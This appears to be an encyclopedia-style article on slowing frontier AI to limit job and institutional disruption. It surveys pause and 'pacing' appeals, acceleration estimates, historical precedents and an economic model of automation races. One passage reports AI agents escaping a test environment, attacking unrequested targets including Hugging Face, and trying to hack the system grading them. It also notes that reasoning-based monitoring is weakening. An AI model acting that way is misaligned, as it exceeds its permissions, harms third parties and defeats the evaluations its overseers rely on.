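# Political and economic disruption from competing AI systems as a reason to slow frontier AI development

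## What the argument claims and how it arose

Companies and governments are competing to build and use more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that they should slow down to avoid disrupting economies and political institutions. Workers might lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, and legislatures might fall years behind the technology they are supposed to regulate. This argument does not depend on AI ever threatening human survival, unlike the better-known case for slowing down, which rests on catastrophic risk (mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control). Most public calls for a slower pace combine the two arguments, and the balance between them has shifted since 2023.

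### The four premises

Taken by itself, the argument from disruption needs four premises:

1. AI is advancing and spreading fast.
2. Competition stops any one company or country from holding back alone.
3. The result harms work, politics or public institutions faster than they can adjust.
4. Slowing down would reduce that harm by more than it costs.

A person can grant three of these and still reject the conclusion, and many critics do.

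The first premise covers both frontier development, the building of AI models more capable than any that exist, and adoption (also called diffusion), the spread of existing AI through firms, governments and households. Development may be fast while adoption is slow, and the evidence for fast development is stronger. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published figures on its own research staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026), AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, logged 3.1 working days of running time by mid-August for every working day of human effort. Before June the ratio had been below one. These figures are relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next, more capable AI. But they measure running time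 rather than output, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Figures from one AI laboratory also don't show how quickly a bank or a tax office will change, and disagreements about jobs often depend on the speed of adoption.

The second premise is about incentives. A firm that replaces its staff with software keeps the savings, while the staff, the shops they used and the government bear much of the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. Some propose an automation tax, a charge on replacing workers with machines, so that firms take this cost into account. AI developers face a similar pressure, since a laboratory that waits falls behind one that doesn't. The three disputes about this premise are whether competition pushes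 firms to automate too much, whether rival AI systems keep one another in check, and whether companies or countries could slow down together.

The third premise depends on how fast AI disrupts society compared with how fast society can adapt. Machines have long taken over workers' jobs or tasks (displacement), and displaced workers have long moved into other occupations (reallocation). An economy can absorb job losses over thirty years that would overwhelm it in three. Some people who accept the premise expect displacement to outrun reallocation, or expect the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, to fall before governments work out a response. Others worry more about elections, courts and regulators. The most far-reaching version is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Evidence on wages,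 financial stability, public opinion and the speed of law-making is relevant to this premise.

Opponents attack the fourth premise most directly, because delay also harms people. Even supporters of a slower pace acknowledge this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who wants to slow AI because of lost jobs has to weigh those jobs against lost cures and show that the extra time would help. Whether it would help is a separate dispute from what a government could slow in practice, and from whether disruption is a strong enough reason compared with the danger of catastrophe.

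### What competes, and what could slow

The phrase "competing AI systems" covers two situations. In the first, companies or states race to build and use AI. For example, if one insurer replaces its telephone claims staff with a chatbot and cuts its prices, a rival that would have preferred to keep its staff may do the same. In the second, AI agents acting for rival parties deal with each other directly, as when a tenant's agent negotiates the rent with the landlord's agent. In both situations, each party's choices depend on what the others do. Racing might lead people to adopt AI sooner than they would like, but agents acting for rivals could cause harm even if adoption stopped growing, for instance when trading programs react to one another and cause a price to fall sharply.

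"Slowing AI" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean slowing frontier development or slowing adoption. A developer that delays training its next model by six months slows frontier development, but its customers can keep finding new uses for the models they already have. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every prescription an AI drafts slows adoption, even if a better model comes out that week. Someone who fears that developers will lose control of a future system has reason to care mostly about frontier development, while someone worried about call-centre staff or voters has at least as much reason to care about adoption, because the models that could affect them may already be on sale.

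"Pacing", a term that took hold in 2026, applies to AI development and means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping their advance.

### From a pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, first brought the idea to a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 31,000 people. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

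The first two of the four questions in that letter concerned social disruption: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether to automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The other two concerned non-human minds that might replace people, and loss of control, which means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. The signers described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and wanted to give society a chance to adapt. The letter contains every part of the argument from disruption except a case that delay would do more good than harm.

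The signers, though, wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. They also listed things for policymakers to build in parallel, including an auditing system and rules on liability, and the last item was institutions to cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)". Six months would have been very little time to build such institutions, and the leading developers did not pause in any case.

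The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, backed by a coalition, is closer to the argument from disruption. It warned that companies racing to deploy AI could replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions.

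By then some AI company leaders had also begun to voice doubts about institutions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. He returned to the point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

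The next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing, so that the option would exist, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,134 signers at its launch on 28 July 2026 (Stan 2026) and 1,171 soon afterwards; Fist and Khan, writing on whether to pace AI's self-improvement, put the number at more than 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

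Their reason was recursive self-improvement. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They stated the competition premise in nearly its standard form, writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. "Society at large" appears once, among those who may need to buy time, and the statement contains nothing about jobs, wages or elections.

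A few signers gave the social reason in personal comments. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that AI may progress far faster than societies and states can adapt, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, expected "unprecedented social and safety risks". Others wrote only about the danger of a runaway process. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, to a nuclear chain reaction.

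The signers may have had less slowing in mind than the word suggests. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of them want AI to move at least as fast as their opponents do, and only want to avoid a sudden jump to a far greater speed. He quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. If that reading is right, pacing would leave the present rate of change in offices and politics much as it is. It would protect people from a later, steeper disruption, which has some value to anyone who accepts the third premise, but people who think AI already moves too fast are asking for something else.

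The calls then became more direct. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and he worried that trained values may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. Monitoring was becoming harder because OpenAI mainly relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and newer models can do more without writing anything down. He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He therefore hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted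 governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Pachocki discusses disruption in a few sentences near the end of the essay. He asks how people will keep their agency when AI could perform most tasks, and how to prevent extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. He does not develop these serious political worries. When he describes OpenAI's priorities, he treats economic growth as a benefit to deliver. He says he kept to safety in AI's own development because he considers it by far the most urgent matter.

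Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within a week and also gave two main reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, chiefly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be an economic disaster caused by loss of control rather than by employers replacing workers.

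"Serious economic disruption" is third in the essay's opening list of risks, after loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. According to the essay, a commercial race to the bottom can make all of these risks more acute. The essay later presents time for public deliberation as a further benefit of pacing, since society must have a say in how people use the technology. The plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps deals with employment or the pace of adoption.

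Amodei also explains why he thought little of the pause proposed in 2023. He didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he thinks, are advanced enough that an extra year or two of study would be useful. His objection is stronger against a pause for alignment research than against a pause to give institutions time to adapt, because a parliament or a school system could have used the time even if researchers had little to learn from GPT-4. The 2023 signers gave both reasons, and Amodei addresses only alignment research.

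Two rivals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, backed the essay within hours (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the measures matched the danger. He cited Anthropic's earlier remark that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

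Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully accepted the point about competition. He thought that a handful of unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' money was likely to produce the worst possible outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asked why the industry should police itself. The question is harder to avoid when the harm is social, because engineers at an AI company can claim special knowledge of whether a model is safe to train, but not of how much unemployment a country should accept. Later proposals give lawmakers a larger role. They include the principles for legislation that Amodei (2026) put forward in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and campaigners' demands for moratoria on new data centres.

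Outside the companies, too, writers on pacing often set the social reasons aside. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, grants that there are many reasons to pace but discusses only existential risk. The argument from disruption appears nearly on its own only in smaller pieces, such as the August 2026 blog post *We Should Slow Down*. Its author expects enormous technological progress within an extremely short period and fears that it will strain a social infrastructure "which is already quite fragile". The author writes that the two companies behind the technology are driven by market competition and the need to justify their valuations, and that a slightly slower pace would give people a chance to adapt.

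## The case that institutions need more time

The case for giving institutions more time rests on the third premise, that AI disrupts society faster than society can adjust. Laws, schools, courts and welfare systems take years to respond, and the harm depends on how far they fall behind. Amodei writes that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of AI workers that each outperform Nobel prizewinners in most fields.

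Much of the delay has a purpose, though some of it is waste. Amodei himself thinks legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments have serious powers and shouldn't use them hastily. A court cannot settle who pays for an AI system's mistake until someone suffers a loss, sues and perhaps appeals. Adults have to plan the education of a child who starts school this year by guessing what jobs will exist when the child leaves in the late 2030s. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years with American or European regulators, by Amodei's figures, and people learn about its side effects from the trials in those years.

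Either faster institutions or slower AI development would narrow the gap between them. Amodei wants drug regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, which would speed up the regulators without slowing AI. People who ask for more time doubt that institutions can speed up very far this way, because a hearing loses much of its purpose if nobody has time to attend.

### The argument from social responses

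*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view that a country should hurry to build AGI before its rivals do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. One defence of hurrying is that researchers can only learn to make advanced AI safe by studying advanced AI. If so, slowing development also slows safety research, and the extra time is of little use.

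People who argue that institutions need more time point to dangers such as misuse, a preventive war against whichever country is about to win the AI race, and a series of disruptions that wears down society's ability to respond until it collapses. Many of these dangers have no purely technical solution, so people also have to reach agreements, restrain dangerous actors and make social systems more resilient.

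The two philosophers also argue that better AI doesn't do this work for institutions. They grant that language models can already improve political deliberation, but they find it implausible that progress in machine learning could be enough to produce an agreement between China and the United States, or to stop competition from gradually shifting power from people to machines. They say those tasks need legislation, public debate and cultural change, and that "many social processes are slow and cannot be sped up arbitrarily".

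Competitors in a race also hide their research from one another, and so from the public, which then cannot deliberate about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing increases risk to the extent that the remedies are social, because those remedies need time and openness, which racing takes away.

They wrote this about catastrophes, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. But their points about time and secrecy don't depend on the size of the harm, so they apply equally to unemployment insurance or election law. Their calculation about safety research also applies to a benefits office or a teacher. If AI develops twice as fast, a better generation of models replaces each one in half the time, and researchers have half as long to learn from it.

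They oppose racing, which is a narrower position than calling for a slowdown, and in 2025 they did not believe that states were racing yet. A government could follow their advice and still let the market set the speed of commercial development. They also don't estimate how much time any particular institution needs, and a policy of pacing would require that estimate.

### Why fast progress is different from gradual progress

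*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways a sudden acceleration in AI progress would differ from the same progress spread over a longer period.

Slowing AI development might reduce the harm from economic disruption, because workers can retire, retrain or move over twenty years in ways that they can't over two. Proponents of a slowdown cite the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that eliminated many American factory jobs after about 2000. Some economists think that structural change of this kind does more harm the faster it comes.

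Institutional inertia is another concern, since regulators, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might all lag behind. The economists also warn that rapid change might give elites a temporary spike in actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. For example, an agency that acquires a new means of surveillance before any law restrains it may be able to influence the law that follows, in which case a short lag would do lasting damage.

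Progress would probably also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and later in messier fields. A court that hears software disputes might then get many more cases while a family court sees little change.

These are conjectures, as the economists themselves say. Their model covers how AI speeds up AI research but does not estimate the harm a fast transition would cause. The China shock is also an imperfect precedent for the argument, since economists still disagree over how much of the damage came from the speed of the change and how much from the concentration of losses in a few towns.

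### How fast AI is advancing

The same economists did estimate whether AI progress has begun to feed itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if nobody added researchers or computing power. In their model it happens when three numbers multiply to more than one:

return on research effort × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

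They set the first number at about one, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources that go into improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, measured using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The second number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

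Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per index point, compounded. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers put their speed-up from AI at roughly fourfold, and on the index's 16-point rise between a Claude model of February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

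The threshold itself is uncertain. One of the listed estimates for growth in algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated return. The calculation is a reasonable first attempt that companies could improve by publishing more data, but it isn't strong evidence either way.

A result below the threshold also would not mean that progress is slow, since companies are in fact adding researchers and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and employs Cunningham, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

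Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to more complicated work. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

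Secrecy meant that a legislator who relied on the public version of Anthropic's report would have known less than the company did about how much time was left. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

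OpenAI's figures show a sharper break. Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

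A sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean a sevenfold change in what AI can do because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Broader indices of capability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The cause of the acceleration is also in doubt. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up.

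The evidence for faster frontier development is good, and a doubling at one leading company is more credible than a sevenfold jump. We can infer much less from it about the pace of adoption, which opponents of a slowdown argue is gradual anyway.

### Enclosure and the early factories

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, made the classic historical case for controlling the speed of change in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Landlords in Tudor England were enclosing open fields and common land, often for sheep pasture, and evicting the people who farmed there. The Crown legislated against enclosure for well over a century without stopping it. Polanyi argued that slowing a trend can be worthwhile even when it can't be stopped, because displaced people need time to find other work. He was disagreeing with the many historians who had treated the laws as a futile attempt to resist progress.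 "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction," he wrote, adding that governments may be able to influence the rate even when they can't influence the direction. By the same reasoning, advanced AI may be worth delaying even if it is inevitable.

Historians dispute whether the laws did slow enclosure. The gentry who enforced them locally were often enclosing land themselves. *The Chronology of English Enclosure, 1500–1914* (Wordie, 1983) estimates that about 45% of England was already enclosed by 1500, and that only about 2% more was enclosed in the sixteenth century and about 24% in the seventeenth. Those figures fit Polanyi's account, in which royal policy held landlords back until the Crown lost its power to do so, but they fit equally well if landlords had less to gain from sheep once grain prices rose faster than wool prices. And if so little land was enclosed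 under the Tudors, the crisis that Polanyi credits the Crown with softening may have been smaller than he believed.

The other case is early industrialisation. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up, and in the second half of the century they grew at least as fast as output, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1800 did not live to benefit. Economists who expect workers to gain in the long run have to account for the sixty years in which wages lagged.

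The size of the lag depends on what workers paid for food, rent and clothes. Charles Feinstein's (1998) price index implies little improvement in real wages for decades, while Gregory Clark's (2005) implies earlier and larger gains. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, goes further and argues that labour's share of income changed little. He attributes slow wage growth largely to slow productivity growth, which in his view makes the period a poor example of rapid labour-saving technology hurting workers.

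Allen thinks that new technology raised the demand for capital and that the savings had to come out of profits, so wages lagged until enough capital had built up. He does not attribute the lag to slow institutions. In his model, a slower Industrial Revolution might have reduced the strain or only prolonged it. Even if he is right about wages, his finding shows that a technology can enrich a country for two generations before most workers gain much, but not that more time would have helped them.

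### Why workers may not keep up this time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts the usual optimistic history of automation but argues that AI will break with it. About 250 years ago, he writes, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better ploughs and threshing machines first made farm workers more productive and better paid. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work, and people moved into factories and later into offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern, and he predicts that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

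His first reason is speed. He writes that in about two years AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all of the code for some engineers, and that people struggle to change jobs or working methods that quickly. His second reason is breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar abilities, so a graduate who lost one to automation could normally switch to another. But AI may take over all three at once, along with any new jobs that appear.

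He also thinks that retraining does little for the people AI displaces, because AI displaces the weaker performers in every field, and then more able ones as it improves, instead of everyone in one field. Machines have usually left some tasks for people, such as loading the raw material, but AI developers look for such gaps and train the next model to close them, often within months.

Only the point about speed directly supports a slower pace. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition unusually painful but would not stop labour markets from eventually recovering. The other reasons suggest that workers may have no other jobs to move into, in which case a slower pace would spread the loss over more years without preventing it. The extra time would then help only if governments used it for something other than retraining, such as providing incomes that don't depend on work.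 Amodei comes close to accepting this when he calls his own remedies, from better data to progressive taxation, ways to buy time before AI can do everything.

His confidence has varied. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he said AI might create more work than it destroys, citing the Jevons paradox. Under this paradox, making something more efficient can increase demand for it instead of reducing it. He also cited Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest component limits a system's speed. If AI does most of a job, the part left to a human may become the valuable part. He repeated his warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

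Facts alone are unlikely to settle this soon. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of a popular technology podcast. Where optimists and pessimists about jobs contradicted each other, nearly half of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts and more than a third were about cause and effect. Present facts and values made up about 7% each. Optimists expected new jobs to replace lost ones, as they have in the past, while many pessimists thought this pattern would break because AI can automate cognitive work. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the result suggests that many people who disagree about how much time is needed to adapt would want much the same outcome.

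When Amodei wrote the January essay, eight months before he called for pacing, he already believed that AI would advance faster than workers and institutions could adapt. But he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, if they denied chips to their rivals.

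### Whether institutions would use the time

The weakest part of the adaptation argument is its assumption that institutions would use the extra years. Early industrial Britain had plenty of time by the standards of AI, but Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833, half a century after the first large cotton mills, and did not make schooling compulsory throughout England until 1880. Pressure from reformers and frightened politicians did more to bring about those laws than the number of years available.

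Two accounts of recent events describe governments responding to AI only after its dangers became visible. Amodei recalls that for several years it was hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. Many became more willing to act after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed in 2026 that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Cunningham and colleagues likewise cite the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, after an earlier laissez-faire stance, as a reason to take political barriers to acceleration more seriously.

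Waiting to legislate can be sensible. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. A law on AI and employment written in 2023 would probably have addressed the wrong jobs. California and New York did act early, passing laws that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures. Those laws help governments anticipate AI's effects, but they don't help people who lose their jobs.

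A slower pace could still help institutions that only react. Suppose a legislature always acts three years after the first harm voters notice. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, the law will be three generations out of date when it passes, but only one and a half if a generation takes two years. A pause before anyone notices a harm would not help such a legislature, since it postpones the harm and the response equally. This favours a sustained slower pace over a single early pause like the one the 2023 letter requested, and it means extra time is most valuable after the first serious shock.

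But if slower change also makes each harm smaller and harder to notice, a legislature that only reacts to problems may never act. Public pressure can also stop projects more easily than it can create programmes. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. That response was fast, but it did not create a training scheme or a benefits system.

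## The case that competition pushes AI use too far

Competition may stop firms and governments from giving institutions extra time to adapt, even if they can all see the harm coming. If insurers replace staff with chatbots and the dismissed workers buy less insurance, an insurer that kept its staff loses sales too. Each insurer may therefore automate more than all of them would choose together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

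### A model of competing firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, gives the most exact version of this claim. It concerns one externality of automation, which is that other firms lose sales when displaced workers spend less. Tsoukalas calls the result "an automation arms race that no amount of individual foresight can prevent" in Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap” That Harms Both Workers*.

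In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. A firm can pay a worker the wage w to do a task, or pay c for AI to do it, so automating the task saves

s = w − c

A displaced worker recovers a fraction η (eta) of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on what these firms sell. Each displaced worker therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

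ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The N firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where the friction k measures how quickly that cost rises.

A firm keeps automating until the next task would add nothing to its profit, which happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. The share it chooses is therefore

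α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Firms deciding together would count all the lost sales, since every lost sale belongs to one of them. Their joint optimum is

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. The first formula does not depend on what rivals do. Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so even a manager who foresees the whole outcome has no reason to stop.

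### A worked example

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, so the saving s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5) and recover 30% of a lost wage (η = 0.3), so each displaced worker costs the firms 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 in sales. With k = 1, the joint optimum is to automate 0.7 − 0.35, or 35% of tasks. Two firms each count half of the lost sales and automate 0.7 − 0.175, or 52.5%. With many firms, each one's share of the loss is close to zero, and they automate 70%.

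The table compares each outcome with no automation at all. It gives the owners' gain per task as a fraction of the original wage.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' remaining income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | 35% | 0.061 | 75.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 0.046 | 63.3% |
| Seven | 65% | 0.016 | 54.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

At 70%, the owners no longer gain anything. They save 0.49 per task by using AI, but they lose 0.245 in sales and spend another 0.245 on integration. Workers have lost almost half their income.

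Owners can do even worse when AI saves them less. Suppose there are two firms, automating a task saves only 0.2, and friction is zero. If one firm automates, it saves 0.2 and loses 0.175 in sales, for a net gain of 0.025, while its rival loses 0.175. If both automate, each saves 0.2 and loses 0.35 in sales, for a net loss of 0.15. A firm is 0.025 better off automating whatever its rival does, so both automate, even though both would be better off if neither did.

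The London Futurists podcast, which interviewed the two economists, points out that a country wanting to limit automation might do better with monopolies. The monopolist in the example stops at 35%, but only to protect its profits, and it brings the usual harms of monopoly. If the model is right, the problem is also more likely to appear in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, than among dominant technology companies.

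One effect of AI progress in the model is to make AI cheaper, which increases the saving s and raises the chosen share and the joint optimum by the same amount. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could keep falling at least fourfold a year. If c were entirely computing cost, one such year would reduce it from 0.3 to 0.075. A very large number of competing firms would then automate 92.5% of tasks, but the joint optimum would also rise, to 57.5%. The gap would stay at 35 percentage points, and owners would keep about 63% of the best possible gain, up from none. Firms acting together would therefore also choose much of the extra automation that follows a fall in price.

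In the model, more capable AI widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can take customers from them, which gives it another reason to automate. Once every firm has automated, each has the same market share it began with. This effect of capability is the model's most direct connection to frontier development, and the rest of the model is about adoption.

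### Why an automation tax works and other policies don't

A policy can narrow the gap only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, doesn't do this because it raises total sales by a fixed amount, however much firms automate. It could widen the gap if the extra sales attracted more firms into the market. A tax on profits fails too, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profits makes the same choices as one that keeps them all.

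Sharing profits with workers helps somewhat, because part of the money returns to the firms as sales. If two firms had to hand over all their profits, they would automate about 47% of tasks, down from 52.5%. But no firm would share profits voluntarily, since most of the extra spending would go to its competitors.

Retraining is more promising because it reduces ℓ itself. If displaced workers recovered their whole wage, the gap would disappear. If their new jobs paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, because each firm would receive only part of the extra spending that its layoffs eventually produced. But Falk and Tsoukalas consider retraining only a partial remedy, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

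Firms could also agree to hold back, but the agreement would have to include all of them. If six of the seven firms in the example agreed, they would automate 40% of tasks and the seventh would still automate 65%. Each member would have a reason to cheat, and firms can't easily see how much of a competitor's work AI does.

The policy that succeeds is an automation tax equal to the sales that a firm takes away from its rivals:

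tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The correct tax on automation comes to 0.175 with two firms and nearly 0.35, about a third of the wage, with very many. Even an inaccurate tax would help. Half the correct rate would close half the gap and recover three-quarters of the lost profit, because automating the last few tasks does the most damage. A government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. It would have to find out how much each firm had automated, but unlike a competitor, it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

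Boston University presents the tax as the only one of six policies that fully works. This is partly a judgement about feasibility, since in the model complete retraining or an agreement among all the firms would also close the gap.

Bill Gates has proposed a "token tax" on AI computing to slow automation and fund retraining, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). Computing is probably easier to measure than displacement. But a token tax would charge a hospital for AI that helps its nurses as well as AI that replaces them, whereas the tax in the model applies only to tasks taken from workers. Either tax would slow adoption without limiting how fast developers could train new models.

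### Do the assumptions hold?

The basic model has one sector. Firms decide only once how much to automate, and their owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Several extensions relax assumptions like these. In one, layoffs push wages down, so automating saves less and firms do less of it. But the incentive to automate disappears only when wages have fallen nearly to the cost of AI.

Economists have mostly criticized a more dramatic version of the story. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a memo written as if in June 2028, in which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, aggressive AI adoption brings record profits and then a disaster. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that a few basic principles rule such stories out. In comments reported by the stock-market website Finviz, another critic, MacDonell, appealed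 to Say's law, arguing that production generates income and that whoever receives the income is likely to spend it.

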